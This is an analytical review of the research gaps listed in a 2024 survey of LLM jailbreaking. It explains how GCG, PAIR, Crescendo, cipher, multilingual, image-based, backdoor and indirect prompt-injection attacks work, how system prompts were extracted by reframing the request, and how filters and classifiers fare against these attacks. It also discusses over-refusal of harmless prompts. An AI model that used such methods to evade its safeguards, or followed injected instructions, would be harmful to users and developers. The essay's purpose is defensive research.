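# Research gaps in "Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models" (Peng et al., 2024)

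## What the survey covers and the terms it uses

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts what text comes next from the text so far. Companies that build chatbots on these models train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with fraud or making a bomb. A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Peng, Bi and colleagues (2024) reviewed the known jailbreaks, the defences against them and the ways of testing both in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. Near the end, they listed eight areas where they thought research was falling short, using terms and classifications from the earlier chapters.

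The review is an arXiv preprint, meaning it was posted without waiting for peer review. The first version appeared in October 2024 with ten authors. The first author, Benji Peng, listed an address at AppCubic, a company in Miami, and most of the others were at universities in the United States and Asia. A second version, with eleven authors, followed in May 2025. A third came later, and a fourth, with fifteen authors, appeared on 27 May 2026. The eight headings in the list of research gaps stayed the same in substance through the third version, and the fourth version has eleven headings.

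Parts of the first version read like a draft. Its statement of objectives includes a question about how generative AI changes the collaboration between human designers and automated systems, which the rest of the paper doesn't address. Its citation for HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful test requests, points to a different paper, on adaptive attacks, by Maksym Andriushchenko and two colleagues. The survey is still useful as a guide to the literature, but these errors are a reason to check a cited paper before relying on the survey's summary of it.

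### Safety training, jailbreaks and prompt injection

An LLM gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Safety training comes afterwards and usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on harmful requests paired with acceptable replies until it tends to produce such replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative replies, developers train a second model to predict those preferences, and they then adjust the LLM to produce replies that the second model scores highly.

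Neither step deletes what the model learned in pretraining. Both make a refusal the likely reply to a certain kind of request and the forbidden answer an unlikely one, but the forbidden answer keeps some probability, and an attacker's job is to raise it. In a 2023 paper that Peng and colleagues cite, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt named two ways in which safety training fails:

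- **Competing objectives.** Developers train one model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can word a request so that obeying some innocent-looking instruction, about the role to play or the form of the reply, conflicts with refusing.
- **Mismatched generalization.** Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request in a rare language or a simple code although its safety training contained no refusals in that form.

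The ability to follow instructions is thus part of the weakness, but developers can't simply remove it because it also makes the product useful.

Prompt injection is a related problem, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. The developer's instructions usually sit in a system prompt, placed before the user's message. The newsletter Turing Post lists conversation history, retrieved documents, tool results and stored memory among the other things a modern application may add to the input. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text, and it may treat a sentence in a retrieved document as a command. Injection is indirect when the attacker's text arrives through a document, web page or tool result.

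Peng and colleagues count prompt injection as a jailbreaking strategy. The two overlap, but the difference matters for defence. In a typical jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants something forbidden. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim, and the injected request may be ordinary, such as forwarding a file. Even a model that refused every forbidden request would still forward the file, because it wasn't trained to refuse that kind of request.

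### Four families of attack

Peng and colleagues sort attacks into prompt-based, model-based, multimodal and multilingual ones.

Prompt-based attacks change only the text that goes into the model. They exploit the model's tendency to follow whatever the prompt sets up and the limited range of phrasings that safety training covers. People write some of these attacks by hand, assigning the model a persona, replacing sensitive words with a cipher, or spreading a request over several turns. Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, opens with a harmless question and escalates by referring back to the model's own replies. Other attacks are automated. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of characters that makes a compliant answer more probable when appended to a request. This search needs the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. Prompt Automatic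 Iterative Refinement (PAIR) does not need gradients. It uses a second LLM to write a prompt, read the target's reply and rewrite the prompt until one succeeds.

In a model-based attack, the attacker interferes with the model's training, its parameters or the way it picks words. These attacks exploit the fact that safety training leaves the underlying capability in place, so someone with enough access can bypass or undo the safeguards. A backdoor attack plants examples in the training data so that a trigger phrase later switches on the bad behaviour. Activation steering alters the model's internal signals while it runs. "Model interrogation" forces the model to choose lower-ranked words, which can bring out an answer it had at first refused to give. The survey also classes weak-to-strong jailbreaking as a backdoor attack, which seems wrong because, by the survey's own description, that method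 uses two small models to shift the word probabilities of a larger one and plants nothing in the training data.

Multimodal attacks exploit the gap between safety training on text and the model's ability to read images. FigStep puts the words of a harmful request in an image so that they bypass safeguards for text. Subtler attacks combine an image and a sentence that are each harmless alone. Multilingual attacks exploit a similar gap between languages. Safety data are mostly in English, so a model may refuse a request in English but answer it in a language with little training text.

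These families group attacks by where the attacker gets in, not by why the attack works. Multimodal attacks, multilingual attacks and ciphers are all cases of mismatched generalization, though the survey puts ciphers in the prompt-based family. Closing the gap for low-resource languages alone would leave the same weakness in other kinds of input.

### Four groups of defences

The defences also come in four groups: prompt-level, model-level, multi-agent and "other".

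Prompt-level defences inspect or rewrite a prompt before the model answers it. The perplexity filter is a simple example. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary prose scores low and the odd strings that GCG produces tend to score high, so a developer can set a threshold and reject everything above it. The cost falls on people whose legitimate prompts happen to look strange. The filter also does little against AutoDAN, a method that breeds fluent jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. Security researchers call an attack adaptive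 when someone has designed or tuned it against the particular defence under test, and good results against older attacks say little about how a defence will hold up against an adaptive one.

Model-level defences change the model itself. In adversarial training, developers add attack prompts to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. Peng and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computing power and may fail against strategies missing from the data, such as persona attacks. They also warn that too much safety fine-tuning leads models to refuse harmless prompts.

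The survey covers one multi-agent defence, AutoDefense, in which several LLMs with different roles examine replies and filter out harmful ones. Peng and colleagues name coordination between the agents as its drawback. The extra model calls for every reply are presumably another drawback.

The last group contains varied methods, including asking a model to check its own output. SafeDecoding, the most technical of them, raises the probability of safety disclaimers and lowers that of word sequences that serve the jailbreak while the model is choosing words. Here too, the model may be overcautious and refuse an innocent prompt that contains a sensitive keyword.

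Peng and colleagues do not quantify these drawbacks in their chapter on defences, which makes it hard to judge which defences are worth using. They also group defences loosely. They place SmoothLLM under "moving target defence", which they explain as switching between models or changing a model's parameters, but in their gap list they describe SmoothLLM as perturbing the prompt and pooling the answers. Their taxonomy has no heading for safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block harmful ones. The closest entries are AutoDefense and output monitoring.

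### Measures of success

The survey lists eight measures. Four of them carry most of the later argument:

- **Attack success rate:** the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden output.
- **True positive rate:** the share of harmful prompts that a defence correctly identifies.
- **False positive rate:** the share of harmless prompts that a defence wrongly blocks.
- **Benign answer rate:** the share of harmless prompts that get a proper answer.

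To see how they relate, suppose a developer puts a filter in front of a chatbot and sends in 100 prompts, 40 harmful and 60 harmless.

| | Filter blocks | Model refuses | Model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 30 | 4 | 6 | 40 |
| Harmless prompts | 6 | 3 | 51 | 60 |

The filter's true positive rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and its false positive rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. The filter misses 25% of harmful prompts, but the model refuses some of those, so the attack success rate is 6 out of 40, or 15%. The benign answer rate is 51 out of 60, or 85%.

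Because real traffic is mostly harmless, a filter with a 10% false positive rate can block far more harmless prompts than attacks. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, then among 100,000 prompts this filter would stop 75 of the 100 attacks and block 9,990 harmless prompts, about 133 for every attack stopped. A developer would probably switch off a filter that blocked so many harmless prompts.

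Transferability is how well an attack works on models other than the one the attacker developed it on. The usual test is to run the finished attack unchanged on a second model and see how often it succeeds. Transferability matters because an attacker can develop a method on a freely downloadable model, whose gradients they can inspect, and then try it on a commercial one. The remaining measures are perplexity, the amount of computation an attack needs, and stealthiness, which is how well an attack escapes detection. The survey's example of stealthiness is an attack with a high success rate, but a high success rate doesn't show that an attack escapes detection.

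### Four complaints about evaluation

Peng and colleagues have four complaints about how researchers run such tests. One is that success is hard to measure when an attack unfolds over a conversation. Suppose an attacker holds 20 conversations of ten messages each, and five of them produce forbidden content once. The success rate is 25% per conversation but only 2.5% per message. The per-message rate means very little for an attack like Crescendo, whose early messages are harmless by design, but a test built around single prompts has no obvious way to measure the per-conversation rate.

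The survey lists fourteen datasets, including AdvBench, a set of adversarial prompts, and SafetyPrompts, which tests models in Chinese. Peng and colleagues also object that such datasets leave out much of the range of harmful content and may be biased towards certain topics or demographic groups. A model can then score well because the test covers harms that its developers had already trained it to avoid.

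Peng and colleagues also complain that there is no accepted protocol, so results from different papers can't be compared. In the invented test above, the success rate was 15%, but it would be 60% if we counted only the ten harmful prompts that got past the filter. The survey's definition of attack success rate also doesn't specify who decides whether an output is harmful. In practice, this is often an automated judge (a language model or classifier), and a stricter judge will produce a lower rate from the same replies. The survey cites JailbreakBench, an open benchmark from 2024 with a standard framework for testing attacks, as an attempt to address the lack of a shared protocol.

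*SoK* (2025), short for "systematization of knowledge", is a survey of prompt security that reports that definitions, evaluation criteria and threat models (assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do) still vary widely across the field. A different *SoK* survey, published by Xu, Hu and colleagues in May 2026, again called existing evaluation practices inadequate. Later work supports this complaint more strongly than the other three.

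The fourth concerns publication. Working jailbreak prompts help attackers as well as researchers, and Peng and colleagues want authors to weigh that risk and add safeguards before releasing them. They cite Divij Handa and colleagues, who withheld part of their jailbreak dataset for this reason. Such caution makes the protocol problem harder to solve, because a common test needs shared prompts. JailbreakBench, for example, maintains a public repository of them.

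## The research gaps listed in October 2024

The list of research gaps is short. Under most of its eight headings, Peng and colleagues describe one or two attacks or defences from other papers and then say more research is needed. They don't say what result would close each gap, so readers have to work that out, and a few headings are too vague for them to do so.

The chapter opens with a small test from October 2024, in which Peng and colleagues asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and Perplexity Pro (a search assistant using the same model) to reveal their system prompts. Both declined a direct request but printed what looked like their system prompts when the request was presented as an ordinary text-processing task. Peng and colleagues treat this as an illustration of how safety measures fail, but it is weak evidence about jailbreaks. They show one successful exchange per product and give no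 success rate. More importantly, a system prompt isn't dangerous the way bomb-making instructions are, and developers may have put little effort into training the model to withhold it, so a model that always leaks its system prompt could still refuse every harmful request.

### Weaknesses of safety training

The first heading has better evidence. PAIR jailbroke GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and PaLM-2 with few queries, and GCG's suffixes worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Peng and colleagues also cite FigStep and the Chain of Utterances attack as signs that new weaknesses keep appearing despite extensive testing. They think the cause is that safety training teaches models to memorize patterns instead of understanding context and intent. They offer no experiment for this explanation and cite only the paper on weak-to-strong jailbreaking.

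*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested a different explanation, that jailbreaks exploit competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Peng et al. mention this explanation only under their seventh heading. To exploit competing objectives, an attacker writes a prompt that makes the model choose between giving the forbidden answer and giving a reply that its training in predicting text and following instructions heavily penalizes. Once the model has begun to comply, its pretraining also favours continuing, because text that starts out helpful rarely turns into a refusal.

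To check this, Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, adapting some of them. GPT-4 answered 3% of them when asked directly. It answered 25% when the researchers added instructions about the form of the reply that left little room for a refusal, and none when they reversed those instructions. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, not just the extra text.

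Wei and colleagues illustrated mismatched generalization with requests written in a common text encoding. The attack succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read the requests, and 34% of the time on GPT-4, a more capable model that could.

Combining the two weaknesses worked far better than using either alone. The best combined attack succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Claude refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, and even refused a harmless question phrased as role-play. But it was still vulnerable to the other kinds of attack, which shows the limits of patching.

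Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data won't fix either problem. The reinforcement learning behind GPT-4's predecessor InstructGPT included terms that kept the model close to its pretrained version, so training always traded safety against other goals. Scaling also gives a model new abilities, each of which safety training has to cover. They therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter can't flag a message it can't decode.

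If Wei and colleagues are right, the better grasp of intent that Peng and colleagues want would not be enough. A model could recognize a harmful request and still answer it because its training gave more weight to following instructions. But Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes it as a "prominent hypothesis" and tries to refine it.

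A safety-trained model would close this gap if it resisted attacks tuned against it, including attacks in languages and formats that its safety training didn't cover, and still answered harmless prompts as often as before.

### Limits of existing defences

The main source under the second heading is *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023). Peng and colleagues cite it as evidence that sophisticated attacks get around detection, input preprocessing and adversarial training. Its results are more mixed than that, and more favourable to simple filters.

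Jain and colleagues tested these defences against GCG. Their perplexity filter caught practically every GCG prompt on five small models. They then assumed the attacker knew about the filter and added low perplexity to the search objective. The resulting prompts almost always passed a filter that scored the whole prompt, but only about 20% passed one that scored it ten tokens at a time. Lowering perplexity further made the attack useless.

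Paraphrasing each prompt with another model cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack, but lowered the quality of ordinary answers by around 10%. It did little for Alpaca, which answered nearly all harmful requests even without an attack. Adversarial training used human-written attack prompts because GCG was too slow to run during training, and GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time afterwards.

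Jain and colleagues concluded that filtering and preprocessing worked much better for language models than similar methods had for image classifiers, because searching over text is slow and clumsy. They warned that better search methods could change this. Peng and colleagues have evidence of such a change in AutoDAN, whose fluent prompts evade perplexity filters. (Two attacks share that name. The gap list cites a gradient-based one, while the chapter on attacks describes one that uses a genetic algorithm.) The pessimism about filters is therefore reasonable, but the evidence for it comes more from AutoDAN than from Jain and colleagues' paper, which supposedly showed that filters were weak.

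The other defence under this heading is SmoothLLM, which Peng and colleagues criticise for the computation it requires and its problems with compatibility across models. They call for defences that take account of meaning and context. That goal is hard to test as stated, but Jain and colleagues suggest a more useful measure, the amount of computation an attacker needs. The GCG attack they studied took 513,000 model evaluations. A defence would close the gap if a successful attack required more computation than realistic attackers have, even when they know how the defence works, without making the product much slower or less helpful.

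### Robust alignment techniques

Under the third heading, Peng and colleagues ask for alignment techniques that work across contexts, "non-natural languages" (presumably ciphers and code) and inputs other than text. They also say these techniques should eliminate undesired behaviours rather than just weaken them, a demand that comes from a theoretical framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds.

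Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, start by assuming that every sentence has a true score $B(s)$ between −1 and +1 for a given behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour after a prompt $s^*$ is the average score of the next sentence it would produce:

$$B_P(s^*) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid s^*)}[B(s)].$$

They then treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

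$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. In this picture, safety training makes $\alpha$ very small. Two more quantities describe the components. The score of $P_-$ is never above some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. And $P_-$ is "$\beta$-distinguishable" from $P_+$, which means that for text $s$ drawn from $P_-$, of any length in sentences,

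$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_-}\left[D_{KL}\big(P_-(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,P_+(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right] > \beta.$$

The divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much evidence the next sentence from $P_-$ gives, on average, that it came from $P_-$. A positive $\beta$ means that each further sentence adds more evidence.

The main theorem says that if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are above zero, then for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. A length of

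$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences is enough. The reason is essentially Bayes' rule. After a prompt $s$, the odds that the model is continuing as its bad component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Each sentence typical of $P_-$ multiplies these odds by roughly $e^{\beta}$, so they grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a billion and $\beta$ is 5. Five such sentences raise the bad component's weight to about 99%. If better safety training cut $\alpha$ a thousandfold, to one in a trillion, the attacker would need fewer than one and a half extra sentences to reach the same weight. If training removed the behaviour instead of reducing it, $\alpha$ would be exactly zero and the odds would stay at zero however long the prompt was.

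Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common protections. The attack length that guarantees success grows in proportion to the length of a protective system prompt. In a conversation, the model's early refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more. Generating $n$ replies and picking the best-behaved one adds only $\log n$ inside the brackets. All of these protections increase the length that guarantees success, but none of them prevents the attack.

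They also ran experiments on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the unwanted behaviour and used its sentences as prompts. The original model lost its good behaviour within a few sentences, close to the length the theory predicted. They estimated that $\beta$ was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the pretrained one. This may mean that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt, but they leave it as a conjecture. The behaviours tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about dangerous instructions.

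The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Real models may not split neatly into two components that stay distinguishable at any length, and sentences don't have one true score. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, while a useful set of harmful instructions is much longer. The proof builds its prompts by sampling from $P_-$, which an attacker can only approximate. A strict limit on prompt length could protect a model with a small enough $\alpha$. The theorems cover only what the model itself produces, not what a separate safety classifier could block.

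The theorem therefore does not prove that every chatbot can be broken, but it does show why a low rate of bad behaviour in ordinary testing is poor evidence of security. It is also hard to check whether a model meets the demand to eliminate a behaviour, because sampling cannot distinguish a probability of one in a trillion from zero. The most convincing evidence would probably be a model that still could not give the forbidden answer after experts had tried to bring it out by fine-tuning.

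The other gaps under this heading are easier to test. Peng and colleagues note that safety data are mostly in English and point to "Self-Defense", a framework that generates training data in other languages. They also cite adversarial images that jailbreak models as a reason for stronger alignment across text and vision. Success would mean that a model refused the same request about equally often in any language or medium it could understand, including those missing from its safety training.

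### Defences against specific attacks

The fourth heading covers the need for defences against multimodal, backdoor and multilingual attacks, but the examples are general defences that are not aimed at any of the three. Directed Representation Optimization tunes a safety prompt to help the model separate harmful from harmless queries. Intention Analysis Prompting has the model assess the user's intention before it answers.

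Under "Beyond Prompt-Based Defenses", Peng and colleagues also recommend work on the model itself. But their only example is Robust Prompt Optimization, which adds a protective suffix to the prompt. They correctly class it as a prompt-level defence in an earlier chapter, where they say it makes models more robust against both known and unknown jailbreaks, whereas in the gap list they say it has limitations against unknown ones. A reader can't tell from the survey which is right.

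The need is real, and each type of attack requires its own test. A defence against backdoors would have to let a defender who didn't know the trigger find it or make it harmless. A defence against image-based or multilingual attacks would have to hold up against attackers who had adapted to it.

### Automatic detection

Under the fifth heading, Peng and colleagues propose using machine learning to detect and stop jailbreaks. Their one example is self-reminders, which wrap the user's query in a system prompt telling the model to respond responsibly. This isn't machine-learned detection, because a self-reminder is text that doesn't classify anything, and the earlier chapter lists it under prompt optimization. SELFDEFEND, which uses an LLM to spot harmful prompts, would have been a better example, but it appears only in the survey's conclusion.

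The heading also doesn't mention that attacks are rare, which is the main practical difficulty. If 100 of 1,000,000 prompts are harmful and a filter catches 95% of them, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
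| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

At a 1% false positive rate, more than 99% of the prompts the filter flagged would be harmless. At 0.05%, a team could plausibly review all 595 flagged prompts by hand, but if the filter blocked them automatically, most of the blocked prompts would still be harmless. The ten-token perplexity filter that Jain and colleagues tested flagged nearly 9% of harmless prompts, which would be about 89,000 here. They called that rate untenable for a filter that rejects prompts outright and suggested passing suspicious prompts to another defence instead.

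Low false positive rates are also hard to measure. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless prompts, a test on 1,000 of them will produce half a false alarm on average, so researchers need tens of thousands of realistic prompts to estimate the rate. A detector would close this gap if it caught most attacks, including ones tuned against it, and wrongly flagged at most a few of every 10,000 harmless prompts from real traffic.

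### Benchmarks

Under the sixth heading, Peng and colleagues call for benchmarks that cover more domains and types of attack. They cite Latent Jailbreak, which tests text, as a sign that multimodal models need benchmarks too. Yet their chapter on evaluation already lists three multimodal benchmarks (VLSafe, MM-SafetyBench and JailbreakV-28K). They don't discuss whether those three are good enough, which is the more important question. They also point to JailbreakBench but leave out HarmBench, which they miscite elsewhere.

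According to the survey, results from different papers can't be compared. More datasets alone wouldn't solve this problem. A better sign of progress would be separate teams testing the same attack on the same model and getting nearly the same success rate, for conversations and images as well as single prompts.

### Ethical and societal questions

The seventh heading combines two unrelated subjects, privacy and ethical guidelines. Peng and colleagues say that multilingual prompts can draw out private information, but the paper they cite, *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), is about multi-step prompts. Its attacks recovered 52 of 88 email addresses that occur often in a public archive of company email, but none of 100 rarer ones. Privacy could have a measurable goal, such as attackers doing no better with the model than they would by guessing.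 Peng and colleagues also call for ethical guidelines, but don't say what the guidelines should require or who should follow them.

The other subject is how a model's capabilities relate to its safety. Here Peng and colleagues cite the two failure modes and repeat the call for safeguards that match the model's sophistication. This is a technical problem that belongs under the first heading, where it would have given the discussion of safety training a much better explanation than memorization.

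### Emerging threats

The last heading is also only a theme. Peng and colleagues say that researchers should explore new threats proactively, giving the example of the word substitution cipher, which got past the safeguards of ChatGPT and GPT-4. That example was not new by October 2024, since Wei and colleagues had described replacing sensitive words as a case of mismatched generalization more than a year earlier.

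Indirect prompt injection would have been a stronger candidate, because it becomes more dangerous as developers connect models to email, files and other tools. The chapter's first sentence cites a paper on it, but none of the eight headings covers it.

No single result could close this gap, because it includes attacks that have not been developed yet. Researchers could still measure progress by freezing a defence and testing it against attacks published afterwards. If it did almost as well against those as against older attacks, that would be some evidence that its developers had fixed a general weakness and not just blocked a list of known prompts.

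## How other jailbreak surveys stated the open problems

The eight headings omit indirect prompt injection, although researchers already knew about it in 2024. Five other reviews from that year suggest that a general view among jailbreak reviewers that the topic didn't belong there only partly explains the omission.

### Five reviews from 2024

*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by what the attacker can see or change. White-box attacks need the model's gradients, its output probabilities or the ability to retrain it, while black-box attacks need only the ability to send prompts. *JailbreakZoo* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by technique and has a chapter on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Its abstract mentions seven types of jailbreak, but its chapters describe eight, five for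 language models and three for vision-language models.

Two other reviews include experiments. In *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested nine attacks and seven defences on three models. In *SoK: Prompt Hacking of Large Language Models*, Rababah, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested popular chatbots and sorted the replies into five classes instead of just success and failure.

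The fifth survey, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) by Usman Anwar and colleagues, has a much wider scope than the others. It sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, and jailbreaks and prompt injection together make up one of the 18 challenges.

| Review | Scope | Basis of taxonomy | Own experiments | Open problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
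| Peng and colleagues | Text, images, languages, backdoors | Where the attacker gets in | One small test of system-prompt leaks | Eight broad headings |
| Yi and colleagues | Attacks and defences for language models | The attacker's access | None | General needs, tied to types of attack |
| Jin and colleagues | Language and vision-language models | Technique | None | Eleven broad directions |
| Xu and colleagues | Attacks and defences for language models | How the prompt is made, or the training gap it exploits | 9 attacks, 7 defences, 3 models | Few, but specific |
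| Rababah and colleagues | Jailbreaking, injection, prompt leaking | The attacker's goal | Tests of popular chatbots | Specific faults in earlier studies |
| Anwar and colleagues | Safety of language models in general | 18 challenges | None | Specific research questions |

The reviews classify even the best-known attacks differently. Peng and colleagues call GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply, a prompt-based attack. Yi and colleagues call it a white-box attack, and Xu and colleagues call it "generative". All three labels are accurate, but only the white-box label shows developers that the attacker needs a model whose gradients are available. Yi and colleagues also classify weak-to-strong jailbreaking better. Peng and colleagues call it a backdoor attack, while Yi and colleagues group it with other attacks that manipulate a model's output probabilities.

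The experiments seem to have made the open problems more specific. Jin and colleagues ask for clear definitions of safety, more transparent models and defences that adapt to new attacks, but it would be hard to tell when these goals had been met. Xu and colleagues describe faults they ran into, which an engineer could start work on now. Some defences decide whether a prompt is malicious by looking for set phrases in the model's reply, so an innocent "I'm sorry, I do not understand" can get a harmless prompt classed as malicious. SmoothLLM and a similar defence were slow because they check many variations of each prompt. Bergeron, which uses a second LLM to watch over the first, was the only defence that worked reasonably well, but the extra model calls made it expensive to run.

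### Strengths and omissions of the 2024 list

The main strength of the survey by Peng and colleagues is its range. It covers adversarial images, low-resource languages, poisoned training data, privacy and the ethics of publishing attacks, together with eight measures and fourteen datasets. It also includes two attempts to explain why safety training fails: Wei and colleagues' failure modes and Wolf and colleagues' theorem. Xu and colleagues cite the first, but their tests leave out images and languages other than English. A newcomer would get a better overview of the subject from Peng and colleagues than from Xu and colleagues, but would not learn more about which defences work.

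Much of the list in Peng et al. also appears in other surveys. Jin and colleagues also call for safety training in more languages, better protection for models that handle images, and comprehensive benchmarks. Xu and colleagues call the lack of a uniform evaluation method a primary challenge for defences, and Anwar and colleagues make a similar complaint about attacks. The agreement between several groups is some evidence that this conclusion was right, although they were all reading much the same papers.

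One important omission from Peng and colleagues' list is fine-tuning by an attacker. Yi and colleagues describe studies in which as few as 100 harmful training examples badly weakened a model's safeguards. Even mostly harmless training data weakened them somewhat, so a company could damage a model's safety by accident while adapting it to its own business. Yi and colleagues call for defences against this, and Jin and colleagues ask for research on how the weights in different layers contribute to an attack's success. Peng and colleagues mention harmless fine-tuning data in their introduction and list a fine-tuning attack among the backdoors, but none of their eight headings covers how to make safety training survive further training. For models that anyone can download and retrain, this is probably a bigger gap than most of those on the list.

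The gap in the survey's coverage of prompt injection is stranger, because the abstract names prompt injection and jailbreaking as the two main attacks. Peng and colleagues define prompt injection as putting malicious instructions inside harmless-looking prompts. They describe PromptInject, a framework in which the attacker writes the prompt directly, but no attack in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page for another person's assistant to follow. The closest is TrojanRAG, which exploits a system that retrieves documents, but they discuss it as a case of poisoned training data. Agents appear in the survey as a defence in which several LLMs check one another's answers. The survey doesn't discuss what happens when an attacker takes control of a model that can send messages or run code.

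Rababah and colleagues, writing in the same month, handle this much better. They treat injection as a separate attack from jailbreaking and from prompt leaking (getting a model to reveal its system prompt), and they distinguish direct from indirect injection. In their example of indirect injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, and when a user asks for a summary of the page, the model directs them to a phishing site.

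Rababah and colleagues rate the risk of prompt injection as "moderate to high" and that of jailbreaking as "very high". That ranking makes some sense for a chatbot that only writes text, but it is hard to defend for an assistant with access to someone's email, because a successful injection can do damage before anyone reads the output.

Anwar and colleagues came closest to stating the problem in a form that researchers could work on. They point out that a model has no robust privilege levels for the different parts of its input, whereas an operating system treats an administrator's command differently from the contents of a file. Jin and colleagues' eleven directions also leave out indirect injection and tool-using agents, so the omission in Peng et al. wasn't unusual. But it was avoidable, because Anwar and colleagues had posted their point about six months before the Peng et al. list appeared.

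### What experiments add

The most useful experiments for judging the 2024 list are in *JailbreakRadar* by Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), first posted in February 2024 under another title. In the final version, they ran 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions from 16 categories in five companies' usage policies, and used GPT-4 Turbo to judge the replies. They then tested eight defences against 16 of the attacks.

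The strongest attack was LAA, a method by Maksym Andriushchenko and two colleagues that starts from a human-written template and improves it by random search. It succeeded on 87% of questions on average, and on all of them for DeepSeek-V3. The table shows how LAA and four other attacks performed against some of the defences. DrAttack, the only one of the five that is new here, disguises a request with harmless-looking synonyms.

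| Attack | No defence | Self-reminder | Perplexity filter | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | 87% | 79% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | 70% | 61% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 51% | 9% | 12% | 2% |
| PAIR | 64% | 57% | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 55% | 63% | 57% | 36% |

These results are relevant to several of the eight headings. Self-reminders, the only example of automatic detection that Peng and colleagues give, lowered the success rate of each of the 16 attacks Chu and colleagues tried by at most nine percentage points. The perplexity filter stopped most GCG attacks but did nothing against AutoDAN, as Peng and colleagues say. Prompt-Guard, a small safety classifier from Meta, stopped LAA and AutoDAN completely, and safety classifiers are the type of defence that has no heading in Peng and colleagues' taxonomy.

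Chu and colleagues think this pattern comes from how each attack starts. LAA and AutoDAN start from known human-written prompts, so their results are similar and easy for a classifier to recognise. PAIR and DrAttack do not start from such prompts and produce more varied text. Chu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to give less priority to methods that modify known prompts.

That advice may be premature. They didn't tune the attacks against the defences, and an attacker who knew about Prompt-Guard could look for starting prompts that it doesn't recognise. The zeros in the table show only that the classifier recognises these attacks in their published form. Their two measures of defence, the share of attacks that get past it and the attack success rate, also leave out harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Xu and colleagues did test harmless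 prompts and found that every defence except Bergeron either let jailbreaks through or blocked too many legitimate requests.

Averaging over all the forbidden questions also hides the most important result, which is how much the attacks help with seriously harmful requests. The nine models answered 42% of the questions with no attack, so an attack that scores 42% does no better on average than asking directly. Two of the three popular human-written templates in the study scored 43%. But the models answered only 3% of direct questions about illegal activities, and the attacks raised this to 42% on average. For questions that break rules about disclosing the use of AI, the rate fell from 94% when asked directly to 67% under attack.

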